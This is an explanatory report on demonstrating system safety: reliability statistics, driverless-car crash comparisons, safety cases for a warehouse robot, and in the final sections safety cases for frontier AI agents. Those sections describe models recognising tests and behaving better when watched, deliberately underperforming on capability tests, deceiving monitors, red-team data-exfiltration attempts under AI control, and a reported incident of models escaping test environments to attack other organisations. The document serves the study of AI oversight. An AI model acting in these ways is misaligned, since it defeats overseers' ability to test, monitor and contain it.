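One possible shortcut is a reliability growth model, which predicts the current failure rate from the bugs already found and fixed. When Butler and Finelli applied such a model to an experimental program, it predicted that developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

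Developers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. In a well-known experiment with 27 versions of one program, coincident failures were much more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently. To show that coincident failures are rare enough, testers would need the same impossibly long test. For example, if versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a hundred-year test would probably not reveal a joint failure.

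Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could reach the same target in about 1.3 years. An emergency shutdown system and an agent that handles short, separate tasks are both closer to this case than a flight controller is. However, systems that receive inputs less often usually take longer to process each one, and someone has to check whether each answer was right.

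Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, approach the problem using Bayes' theorem, a rule for combining earlier beliefs with new evidence. If an observer with no earlier beliefs about a program watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing, the observer should give it an even chance of running for another 1,000 failure-free hours. To give it an even chance of running for a billion failure-free hours, the observer would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing.

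They also point out that debugging brings diminishing returns because the most frequent faults show up first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A good record with earlier products gives only limited assurance about the next one. If a company's first ten products all met the target, and an assessor knows nothing else, the chance that the eleventh will meet it is 11 in 12. They conclude that engineers who achieved an extremely low failure rate wouldn't know it until the product had been in use for a very long time.

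One option is to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which engineers may never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Testers can check that rate, as the table above shows, and separate safety devices have to provide the rest of the protection.

### Adding prior evidence

The Bayesian approach lets engineers shorten a test if they already have good reasons to trust the system. But it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can justify. When the data contain few or no failures, the result depends heavily on these guesses.

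In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only the beliefs they can defend. A theorem then identifies the probability distribution that fits those beliefs and gives the least favourable answer. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to driverless cars. The maker aims for cars 100 times safer than American drivers were in 2013, when their death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Before any driving on public roads, an assessor is 90% confident that the cars meet this goal, perhaps because a simple, verified safety system backs up the neural networks.

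In the least favourable case, the 90% belongs entirely to cars that only just meet the goal. The other 10% belongs to cars barely worse than human drivers, which are the hardest bad cars to expose. The calculation then has four steps:

1. Before the test, the odds that the car is good are 9 to 1.
2. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the test must multiply the odds by 19 ÷ 9, or about 2.1.
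3. A bad car has a death rate of *p* per mile and a good car a rate of ε. Driving *n* miles without a death multiplies the odds by e^((*p* − ε)*n*).
4. With *p* = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and ε one hundredth of that, *n* is about 69 million miles.

The basic formula requires 275 million miles for the same claim. But the conservative method requires 476 million if the assessor starts with only 10% confidence that the cars meet the goal.

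The savings depend on having evidence for the 90%, such as the record of earlier cars with similar safety systems, and Littlewood and Strigini doubt that developers usually have enough. The calculation also assumes that the car and its surroundings don't change. If the maker releases a new version after 69 million miles and the assessor is certain that it is no worse, the old miles still count in full. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own if the assessor is 99% certain, and about 170 million if the assessor is 80% certain.

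The method is also very sensitive to failures. By their formula, a single death in this example raises the required distance from 69 million to about 1.6 billion miles. After a death, the least favourable assumption is that a death would be almost impossible with a good car, so the death is strong evidence that this car is not good.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the approach to tests that may depend on one another. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) adds that records need to distinguish between types of failure. A car's safety monitor can fail by braking needlessly or by missing a hazard. If the log gives the number of failures but not their type, even an assessor who is trying to be cautious can reach a dangerously optimistic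 conclusion. The type is often hard to establish, because once the monitor has braked, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise.

### Driverless cars

The figure of 275 million miles comes from a 2016 study by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and they would have to do it without a death. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers would take about 5 billion miles, or more than 200 years.

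Accumulating miles is a much smaller obstacle now. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports driving 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. About 100 million of those came in the first half of 2026.

Several studies compare Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers. Waymo's own researchers published a peer-reviewed comparison in 2025, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the main results. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an earlier study that used insurance claims. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, carried out an independent study. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which is still a preprint, compares federal reports on automated vehicles with state records of human drivers' crashes.

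| Comparison | Driverless miles | Human baseline | Result for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims, 2024 | 25.3 million | liability claims in the same areas | 88% fewer claims for property damage, 92% fewer for injury |
| Waymo's researchers, 2025 | 56.7 million | police-reported crashes | 85% fewer suspected serious injuries |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2026 | about 50 million | police-reported crashes in the same areas and years | 68% fewer reportable crashes, 81% fewer with injuries |
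| Waymo, June 2026 | 271.3 million | police-reported crashes, adjusted for location and, for injuries, under-reporting | 82% fewer crashes with injuries, 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths |

The main dispute is over what counts as a crash. Waymo has to report even slight contact, while human drivers often don't call the police after a minor collision, so the IIHS researchers read the federal reports and judged which of Waymo's crashes a reasonable person would have reported. They counted 22% of the 736 crashes, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, but it would have been 37% lower if the researchers had judged twice as many of its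 crashes reportable.

The injury figures are less sensitive to such judgements. Waymo assumes in its baseline that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Without that assumption, its 82% reduction would still be about 74%.

The choice of roads also affects the baseline. Waymo adjusts each city's average to the districts where its cars drive most, while the IIHS study used regional mileage. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer crashes with injuries, while IIHS found 35% fewer reportable crashes of all kinds. In Austin, IIHS found 4% more reportable crashes, but the sample was small. These results don't contradict each other, because they cover different outcomes and different periods.

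Waymo supplies its mileage voluntarily, and other companies don't have to publish comparable figures. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) offers a partial check that doesn't require mileage. It compares the mix of crash types and finds the same pattern as Waymo's researchers, with intersection and single-vehicle crashes falling most. This approach covers every company that files federal reports, but it can't show whether their cars crash less often overall.

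### Which severities the record can settle

The number of expected crashes largely determines what the data can settle. Waymo's published rates and reductions imply these totals for 271.3 million miles:

| Severity | Expected at the human rate | Recorded for Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 |

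Chance can't explain the first two differences, and errors in the baselines would have to be very large to reverse them. The third row contains only three Waymo crashes, but even allowing for chance, the long-run figure is unlikely to exceed about nine, which would still be a reduction of about 85%. This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars cause or suffer fewer injuries on these city streets.

Results for single cities can mislead. In Atlanta, Waymo lists 100% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same 8.6 million miles. By the formula above, drivers no safer than average would have a 15% chance of no serious crashes.

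At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths over that distance, Waymo would fall just short of showing with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. The national rate is also a poor baseline, because it includes motorways and country roads, which Waymo's comparison leaves out. Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries, which is statistically sensible but doesn't show whether its cars kill fewer people.

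The record also combines many versions of the software. Human drivers mostly make separate mistakes, but an error in a new version could affect every car in the fleet on the same day. The past average gives little information about that risk. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey concludes only that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

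### What changes for language-model agents

Cars also meet new situations, but most trips resemble earlier ones, and few people try to make a car crash. The online shop's database agent has neither advantage. Suppose it completes 30,000 typical tasks without failure, and then employees start using it for supplier contracts. If these make up 1% of its work and it fails at 5% of them, its overall failure rate is 1 in 2,000, five times the rate the test ruled out. Littlewood and Strigini observed that an operating system's reliability varies greatly between sites, and that nobody knew how to predict it at one site from tests at another.

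Attackers are a deeper problem because they choose the inputs. A particular phrase in an e-mail might make the agent leak data every time, yet appear in none of the 30,000 tests. In normal use, the phrase would barely raise the failure rate. But an attacker who discovers it can use it in every message, and the measured rate then no longer predicts how often the agent will fail.

Model updates limit how much evidence the shop can gather. An agent that handles 1,000 tasks a day takes a month to complete 30,000. If the supplier replaced the model every month, the shop would have to start again each time it reached that number. The shop could use conservative Bayesian inference to carry over some of the evidence, but only if it had good reason to believe that the new model was no worse.

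### When a model recognises a test

Tests are also poor evidence if the agent can tell it is being tested and behaves better as a result. Apollo Research, a company that examines AI models for deceptive behaviour, studied this with OpenAI by giving reasoning models opportunities to act covertly. The share of test runs in which a model's written reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during training. The true rate of recognition may be higher, since a model can recognise a test without writing that down. The two companies also found that models acted covertly less often when they believed they were being tested.

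Other measurements from 2025 also suggest that models can often recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues showed models a mix of test and real conversations. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test conversation as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. In its report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of the conversations from an automated audit. When its researchers suppressed internal activity associated with recognising tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more often.

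The tests an agent recognises are unlikely to be a random sample, because the tests that look most artificial are often those that offer a chance to do serious harm, such as one that leaves an administrator password unguarded in an otherwise empty folder. If the agent recognised 20% of its tests at random and behaved well in those, testers could compensate by running a quarter more tests. But if it recognises every test that offers a chance to do serious harm, running more of them won't reveal what it would do with a real password. Developers can make tests more realistic by replaying tasks from the agent's logs, although the logs will contain few opportunities for serious harm.

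### Credit for service history

Safety standards allow operating experience as evidence, but only under strict conditions. ISO 26262, the safety standard for cars, accepts a "proven in use" argument for an existing component. At the standard's highest level, ASIL D, the component needs about 1.2 billion hours of service without a relevant incident. This figure comes from the formula at the start of the section, with a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour and a confidence of only 70%. A million cars driven 400 hours a year would reach it in three years, so the requirement is realistic for a mass-produced part.

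Zhao and colleagues note that IEC 61508 and the railway standard EN 50129 have similar provisions. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* adds that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating SIL 4 software, while recognising that extremely low failure rates are hard to demonstrate this way. DO-178C lets an applicant propose service history as an alternative to some of the usual evidence. The applicant must show that the earlier use resembles the intended use, that the software's configuration was under control, and that users reliably reported problems.

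Waymo can meet the reporting condition better than most, because federal rules require it to report crashes and its cars record them in detail. Its changing software is a bigger problem, because *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires testing that supports a reliability claim to use the same version of the software. Under a standard, 271 million miles driven with many versions would therefore count as weaker evidence than the same distance driven with one.

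The shop's agent would have trouble meeting any of these conditions. Its tasks change, its supplier can replace the model, and many of its failures leave no visible sign. If it wrongly deletes records, the mistake may go unreported until someone looks for them, perhaps years later.

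## How a safety case joins evidence into an argument

A proof about a robot's monitor, a brake test and a year of accident-free service each support a different, limited claim. A safety case connects such evidence to the claim people care about, which is that the system is acceptably safe. It has five basic parts:

- A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the brakes can stop the robot within 2.2 metres".
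- Evidence is a record that supports a claim, such as a test report.
- An argument explains why the evidence, or a set of lower claims, supports a higher claim.
- Context defines terms and states conditions, such as the type of floor and the weight of the load.
- An assumption is something the writers take to be true without giving evidence for it.

Writers can set out a safety case in prose, but a diagram shows more clearly which claims depend on which evidence. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) as the most used graphical notation. In GSN, rectangles represent claims, parallelograms represent arguments and circles represent evidence, while a small diamond marks a claim that still needs support. The main alternative is Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), which is built from the three elements in its name.

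### A safety case for the warehouse robot

Suppose the makers of the warehouse robot claim that, within its operational design domain, it stops before touching anyone. The domain is one warehouse with a dry, level floor and no blind corners, where adults walk at up to 1.5 m/s. A context note limits failures to one in 100,000 hours, the highest rate that SIL 1 permits. Four lower claims support the top one.

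| Subject | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | It triggers the brakes in time whenever the scanner reports a person within 5.5 m | Proof about the program, timing measurements |
| Detection | The scanner reports every person by that distance, with an error of at most 0.15 m | 2,000 trials with people walking towards the robot |
| Braking | The loaded robot slows by at least 1 m/s every second | Brake tests on the warehouse floor |
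| Maintenance | The scanner and brakes keep working as well as they did in the tests | Daily checks, cleaning and repair records |

The stopping calculation for a person walking towards the robot joins the first three claims. If the fourth claim holds, the others stay true as the robot ages. The case also assumes that nobody runs. If someone creates a blind corner by stacking pallets, the robot is outside its domain and the top claim no longer covers it.

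### Reflective clothing

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or the argument for it. Suppose a lorry driver walks into the warehouse in high-visibility trousers with reflective bands at the scanner's height. The bands reflect so much light that they overload the scanner's receiver, and its software discards the reading as a fault. Similarly, in IIHS tests published in 2025, two of the three cars tested, all with automatic braking, often hit a dummy wearing reflective strips.

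Yu and colleagues explain that GSN has symbols for two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a counter-argument, with its own support, that a claim is false. For example, a log might show that the scanner missed the driver, which would make the detection claim false. An undercutting defeater weakens the argument without showing that its conclusion is false. For example, a reviewer might notice that everyone in the 2,000 trials wore ordinary clothes. The scanner may still detect reflective clothing, but the trials didn't test that.

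In either case, the detection claim loses its support, and so does the top claim. The monitor claim still holds because it concerns only people whom the scanner reports. The braking and maintenance claims also hold, although maintenance now only preserves a faulty scanner. The engineers therefore don't have to repeat the proof or the brake tests.

The engineers could try to restore the detection claim with more trials. If the robot meets someone in reflective clothing twice an hour, and every miss leads to a collision, the scanner may miss at most one such person in 200,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 600,000 trials without a miss. A better remedy is to change the software so that it treats an overloaded receiver as an obstacle. The evidence would then include measurements showing that the receiver detects every reflection too weak to overload it, and trials with reflective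 clothing at different distances and angles. They would also have to repeat some of the old trials because the software had changed.

The warehouse could ban reflective clothing instead, which would narrow the operational design domain. The safety case would then need evidence that visiting lorry drivers obey the ban.

### AMLAS: a safety case for a learned component

The engineers might also add a camera and a neural network trained to recognise people. The University of York developed a method for building a safety case for such a component, called AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

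1. **Scoping.** Engineers decide which of the robot's safety requirements the network must meet. If the scanner reliably finds people in ordinary clothes, the network may need to find only those in reflective ones.
2. **Requirements.** They translate this into properties they can measure. These must cover performance, such as how often the network finds a person, and robustness to changes such as poor light or an unusual posture.
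3. **Data.** They specify what the images must contain, then collect separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
4. **Learning.** Developers train several candidate networks, record their decisions and choose one using the internal test data.
5. **Verification.** Testers check the chosen network on the verification data, which the developers haven't seen.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the network on the robot and test it with the real hardware.

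At the end of each stage, engineers fill in a ready-made argument pattern with their own claims and evidence. According to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), the whole process produces 34 pieces of evidence.

The data stage partly replaces the traceability that engineers have for ordinary software. Engineers can't say which weights deal with people kneeling in dim light, but they can check that the training images include such people. Hawkins and colleagues require them to consider whether the data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Completeness soon becomes difficult, as in their example of a network that must recognise 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction, a total of 16,856 combinations. Hawkins and colleagues accept that complete data is impossible for most practical systems, so developers must identify the gaps and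 explain why they are tolerable.

The requirements stage leaves room for serious mistakes. One of the guidance's examples requires the network to identify any person in an area "with an accuracy of at least 0.93". If the network misses 7% of images at random, it will miss the same person five times in a row less than twice in a million attempts. But if it misses the same 7% of people in every image, because of their clothing for example, the robot will never see them. Both networks meet the requirement, so engineers have to recognise for themselves that the safety case also needs a claim about how the errors depend on one another.

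*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* contains a full AMLAS safety case for a network that recognises pedestrians for a car's emergency brake. It shows that a team can complete every stage, but gives little evidence about safety on real roads because the car exists only in a simulator and has a deliberately small operational design domain. AMLAS was designed mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples before they enter service. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to systems that learn by trial and reward.

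### SACE: the whole system in its surroundings

AMLAS assumes that engineers have given the network the right safety requirements. York's companion method, SACE, covers the steps that lead to those requirements. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes eight stages, illustrated here with the warehouse robot.

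| Stage | What engineers must establish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | Where and how the system will work | Floors, aisles, people and their clothing |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Which decisions could cause harm, and when | The robot keeps its speed with a person ahead |
| 3. Safe operating concept | How the whole system must behave | It stops before reaching anyone, and slows down if its long-range sensor fails |
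| 4. Safety requirements | What each part must do | Scanner range, reaction time, braking |
| 5. Design | That the design can meet the requirements | The monitor can cut motor power without the navigation software |
| 6. Hazardous failures | Which new dangers the design brings | A loose cable disconnects the monitor from the brakes |
| 7. Operation outside the context | What happens when conditions change | A burst pipe wets the floor |
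| 8. Verification | That the system meets the requirements | Component tests, simulation, trials in the warehouse |

The first stage is the best chance to find the clothing problem. Hawkins and colleagues describe an office robot whose makers list "doors" among its surroundings but not what the doors are made of, even though a laser scanner may not detect a translucent one. The term "adults" is similarly too vague for the warehouse, but describing every fabric would produce more combinations than anyone could analyse.

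In the second stage, engineers compare what is in the robot's path with what the robot believes is there. If it wrongly believes the path is clear, continuing at full speed leads to a collision, and the robot can't steer around an object it doesn't know about. Unlike the proofs about BDI agents, this analysis includes cases in which the robot's beliefs are wrong.

The seventh stage deals with systems that leave their intended conditions, perhaps without detecting it. Hawkins and colleagues describe a farm robot that can work in rain but not in snow, and can't tell when sleet has become snow. Engineers may need an indirect measurement, such as the setting of a car's automatic windscreen wipers, which the car can use to estimate whether the rain is too heavy. The warehouse robot could use wheel slip to detect a wet floor, but its wheels may not slip until it brakes, which could be too late.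 Handing control to a person can also be too slow. Drivers in one experiment needed about 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking over.

Engineers who use SACE must already have a definition of "sufficiently safe". A public consultation by the UK's Law Commission offered three for driverless cars: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, or safer than the average driver. None of them won a majority. SACE covers only work done before the system enters service, so the system's owner needs other procedures for operating and maintaining it.

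### UL 4600 and driverless vehicles

UL 4600, a 2020 American standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, requires a safety case but sets no minimum number of test miles or maximum crash rate. The developer chooses the claims and supports them, and an independent assessor examines the result. To make omissions less likely, the standard includes long lists of topics to consider and common mistakes to avoid. Some topics are compulsory, but the developer can leave out others if it records a reason.

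UL 4600 also requires developers to keep checking their claims after launch, using measurements called safety performance indicators. The warehouse could count how often a robot stops less than half a metre from someone. If the safety case predicts one such event a year and three occur in the first month, some claim is probably false, and the engineers can look for the cause before an accident happens.

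Aurora, an American developer of driverless lorries, published the upper levels of its safety case in 2021. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it:

- The vehicles are safe in normal operation.
- They remain safe when something fails.
- The company finds and corrects safety problems.
- The vehicles can cope with foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events.
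- The company itself is trustworthy.

The last claim covers matters such as management and safety culture, which engineers can't test on a road. Aurora announced in 2025 that it had completed the case for driverless runs between Dallas and Houston. Within weeks, it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of Paccar, the lorries' manufacturer. Aurora maintained that the observer wasn't needed for safety. Outsiders can examine the structure of Aurora's argument, but they can't judge whether its claims are true because the company hasn't published most of the evidence.

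### Doubts and confidence in Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield, of City, University of London, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI, have proposed a stricter form of safety case called Assurance 2.0. It builds on CAE and limits writers to a few standard kinds of argument. If a writer splits a claim into parts, for example, a separate claim must justify why those parts are enough. Writers must also separate what they measured from what they want to conclude. Before going from "the scanner detected everyone in 2,000 trials" to "the scanner detects everyone in the warehouse", someone should ask whether the people in the trials were dressed like the people in the warehouse.

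Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to look for defeaters throughout the project and keep them in the safety case, along with the team's answers. A reviewer can then see which doubts they considered. Some doubts will remain, and the developers must record why they accept them. The aim is an argument so thorough that no plausible new information would change the decision.

An assessor can judge a piece of evidence by comparing how likely it would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Suppose the claim is that a scanner never misses people in reflective clothing, and the alternative is that it misses 1% of them. If the scanner detects everyone in ordinary clothes, trials in ordinary clothes would produce no misses in either case, so they are no evidence for the claim, however many are run. In 300 trials with reflective clothing, a scanner that misses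 1% would have only about a 5% chance of producing no misses. A clean result would therefore be about 20 times as likely with a scanner that never misses.

Combining such figures into a single number for the whole case is much harder. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure of each of the robot's four lower claims. The confidence that all four are true is 81% if the doubts are independent, 95% if the claims could fail only together, and 80% if no two could fail together. Splitting the same argument into 20 claims, each with 95% confidence, reduces the figure for independent doubts to 36%, although the extra detail may make the argument easier to check. If nobody has thought of reflective clothing, none of these numbers accounts for it.

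In a 2017 review of methods for calculating confidence, Graydon and Holloway found little evidence that any of them gave trustworthy results, and showed that they could give implausible ones. Bloomfield and Rushby allow probabilities but argue that no single number can express confidence in a safety case. Their method still relies on someone to think of the relevant defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong.

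### The Nimrod safety case

An RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. According to *DesCert*, the fire began 90 seconds after mid-air refuelling, because leaking fuel had touched a hot pipe. The aircraft's existing safety case had not identified this danger.

Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review*, says in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the manufacturer took four years to write the safety case and charged several hundred thousand pounds. Nobody at the base that flew and maintained the aircraft took part, and few people there knew the document existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation. About 40% of the risks, including the one that proved fatal, were still open or poorly controlled.

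The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, according to the review's summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*. They treated the safety case as paperwork. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs. Engineers who have to argue that a system is safe are especially prone to it. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists confirmation bias among the main criticisms of safety cases, along with poor guidance on writing good arguments, difficulty expressing uncertainty and dependence on the regulator's culture.

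Haddon-Cave also warns that GSN can encourage the problem, because the diagram starts from the conclusion that the system is safe. He has seen diagrams several yards long, and thinks their complexity gives people false comfort. But he considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended that the armed forces write their own short, easily understood safety cases, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment. He also wanted to call them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming safety. The government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, but not the new name, according to *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), a presentation by the UK Military Aviation Authority, which Britain set up after the review.

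Involving the maintainers is probably the most useful of these remedies, because they would have known about the fuel leaks, which had been occurring since the 1970s. A warehouse worker would likewise know that lorry drivers wear reflective trousers. Brevity is harder for agents, because the robot's camera alone needs 34 pieces of evidence under AMLAS and a short summary could leave out the one that matters.

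*DesCert* suggests changing the design so that it needs a simpler argument. It recommends building the argument alongside the software, because a gap found at the end may be too expensive to fix. It also favours designs whose flaws a sceptical reviewer can spot easily. In the Nimrod, a rule that fuel and hot surfaces must be kept apart would have been easy to check. For the warehouse, the simplest solution may be to fence off the robots' aisles and fit gates that cut the motors' power when someone opens them. The safety case would then depend on the fence and the gates, so the trouser tests would be unnecessary.

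### Safety cases written and reviewed by language models

A full safety case can be too long to review well. Yu and colleagues mention one for an air traffic control system that may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. They note that reviewers who have to find the argument in so much material may end up commenting on its presentation instead of its reasoning.

Yu and colleagues asked four language models to review safety cases from medicine, the car industry and computing. They wrote established review criteria as formal rules and used these in their instructions to the models. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models found some real problems, but they also made things up and gave advice too general to be useful, so Yu and colleagues conclude that people still have to check the reviews. Newer models would probably do better, but the study scored the reviews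 for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, and a review can do well on all three and still miss the most dangerous gap in the safety case.

Language models can also help write material for a safety case. *Property-Driven Continuous Assurance of Software Designs* describes a prototype in which a model drafts requirements in the DesCert project's restricted language. The project's conventional tools then check the drafts, and engineers can review each requirement. This division of labour is sensible because the tools don't share the model's weaknesses. If one language model wrote the robot's safety case and a similar one reviewed it, both might overlook reflective clothing. Language models also make it easier to produce more documents, but the Nimrod had plenty of documents and was still unsafe.

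### Arguments and checklists

A fixed list of requirements works well when engineers know from experience what can go wrong. For example, the international standard for safety laser scanners requires tests with the kind of reflective material used in high-visibility clothing. A company writing its own argument from scratch could easily have missed the robot's fault, but buying a scanner certified to that standard would have avoided it, even if nobody at the company had thought about reflective clothing.

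A new technology has not yet had the accidents that would fill such a list. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) quotes a NASA report that calls the assurance case "the most suitable method" for organising the arguments and evidence for increasingly autonomous systems. It also notes that EASA, the European aviation regulator, did not explicitly mention assurance cases in its machine learning guidance at the time.

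But a safety case depends more on its reviewer than a checklist does. Two auditors with a checklist will usually agree on whether the tests executed every statement in a program, but they may disagree about whether 2,000 trials represent the people in a warehouse. The developer also almost always knows more about the system than they do. Haddon-Cave says that safety cases need people with the skill to challenge assumptions, but often lack them. A reviewer who has never worked in a warehouse could read the robot's safety case, find no error in its logic and approve it.

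## Safety cases for frontier AI agents

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day, including those that run language-model agents. In 2024, two groups of researchers proposed that companies developing these models write safety cases for them. Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments a safety case could use into a few types. Buhl and colleagues argued in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop (which includes training it) or deploy.

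*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes how quickly the idea of safety cases spread. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety frameworks, and Britain's AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024.

The warehouse robot's makers could choose a tolerable injury rate and run enough trials to check it. Clymer and colleagues address catastrophes, which they define as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Developers can't measure the rate of such events in trials, so the safety argument has to rely on less direct evidence.

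### What developers can argue

Most of the proposed safety cases use one or more of three arguments.

| Argument | Typical evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't do the harm | It fails tests of the skills that the harm requires | The testers didn't bring out its full ability, or it failed on purpose |
| Safeguards would stop the harm | Testers attack the safeguards and don't get through | The model finds a route that the testers missed |
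| The model can be trusted not to do the harm | It behaves well in tests, and its training didn't reward deception | It behaves well only when it recognises a test |

The first argument, that the agent is unable to cause the harm, is the easiest to check because it requires no knowledge of how the model is inclined to behave. If an agent can't solve beginners' hacking exercises, it almost certainly can't break into a bank. But better instructions, extra tools or further training can raise a model's score considerably, so the testers have to show that they tried as hard as a real attacker would. The argument also stops holding as models improve. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports early evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. A developer can't argue that such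 a model is unable to carry out cyberattacks.

The argument from trust needs evidence about behaviour that the model may have reason to hide. Apollo Research is due to test an argument of this kind at OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, lists its four claims: training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, tough testing does not bring out such behaviour, models have not attempted it in internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The second and third claims could look true only because a model hid its attempts, so both depend on the fourth.

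That fourth claim is getting harder to support. Monitors rely heavily on the reasoning a model writes before it acts. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, mentions a drop in how useful this reasoning was to monitors in Astra-class models.

Clymer and colleagues describe a fourth argument for future systems, in which developers rely on the judgement of AI advisers that they have good reason to trust. The developers first need a safety case for those advisers.

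Developers can combine the arguments, but multiplying their failure rates can understate the risk. Suppose a model turns against its developers in 1% of cases and a monitor misses 1% of harmful actions. If these failures were independent, harm would get through in one case in 10,000. But a model that has turned against its developers may also try to deceive the monitor, which may then miss far more than 1%. The shutdown device in the chemical plant had a similar weakness when it shared a pressure gauge with the control computer, although a gauge failure would be accidental.

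### A control argument for a coding agent

*A sketch of an AI control safety case*, published in 2025 by researchers at the AI Security Institute and elsewhere, is an example of the second argument. It concerns a hypothetical language-model agent that works inside an AI company and has access to sensitive information. The top claim is that the agent won't send this information outside the company. The researchers assume that the agent might try to, and argue that the safeguards would stop it.

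The evidence comes from a "control evaluation". A red team, which is a group of testers who play the attacker, prepares models that deliberately try to steal data in a copy of the agent's working environment. The company's monitors and other safeguards try to stop them. Three claims then connect the result to the real agent:

- The red team's models are at least as good at stealing data as the real agent would be.
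- The safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the copy.
- The developers extrapolate cautiously from the test results to the probability of a theft in real use.

Suppose the red team makes 300 attempts and none succeeds. By the formula for tests without failures, the company can rule out a success rate above 1% with 95% confidence. If the real agent makes one attempt, its chance of success is at most about 1%. If the company catches the attempt, it can shut the agent down.

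The result is much less reassuring if the company runs many copies of the agent. If 100 copies each make one attempt before anyone reacts, and each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 63%. The safety case therefore needs a further claim about how quickly the company can stop every copy.

Each claim has its own defeater. The first is undermined if the real agent can use a trick that the red team never thought of, and the second fails if the real network contains a service that the copy left out. In either case, the record of the 300 attempts is still accurate, but it no longer supports the top claim.

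### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their testing environments and attacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI's account of 18 November, describes safety cases as a new process, but the tests already relied on an implicit claim that the models could not affect systems outside their environments.

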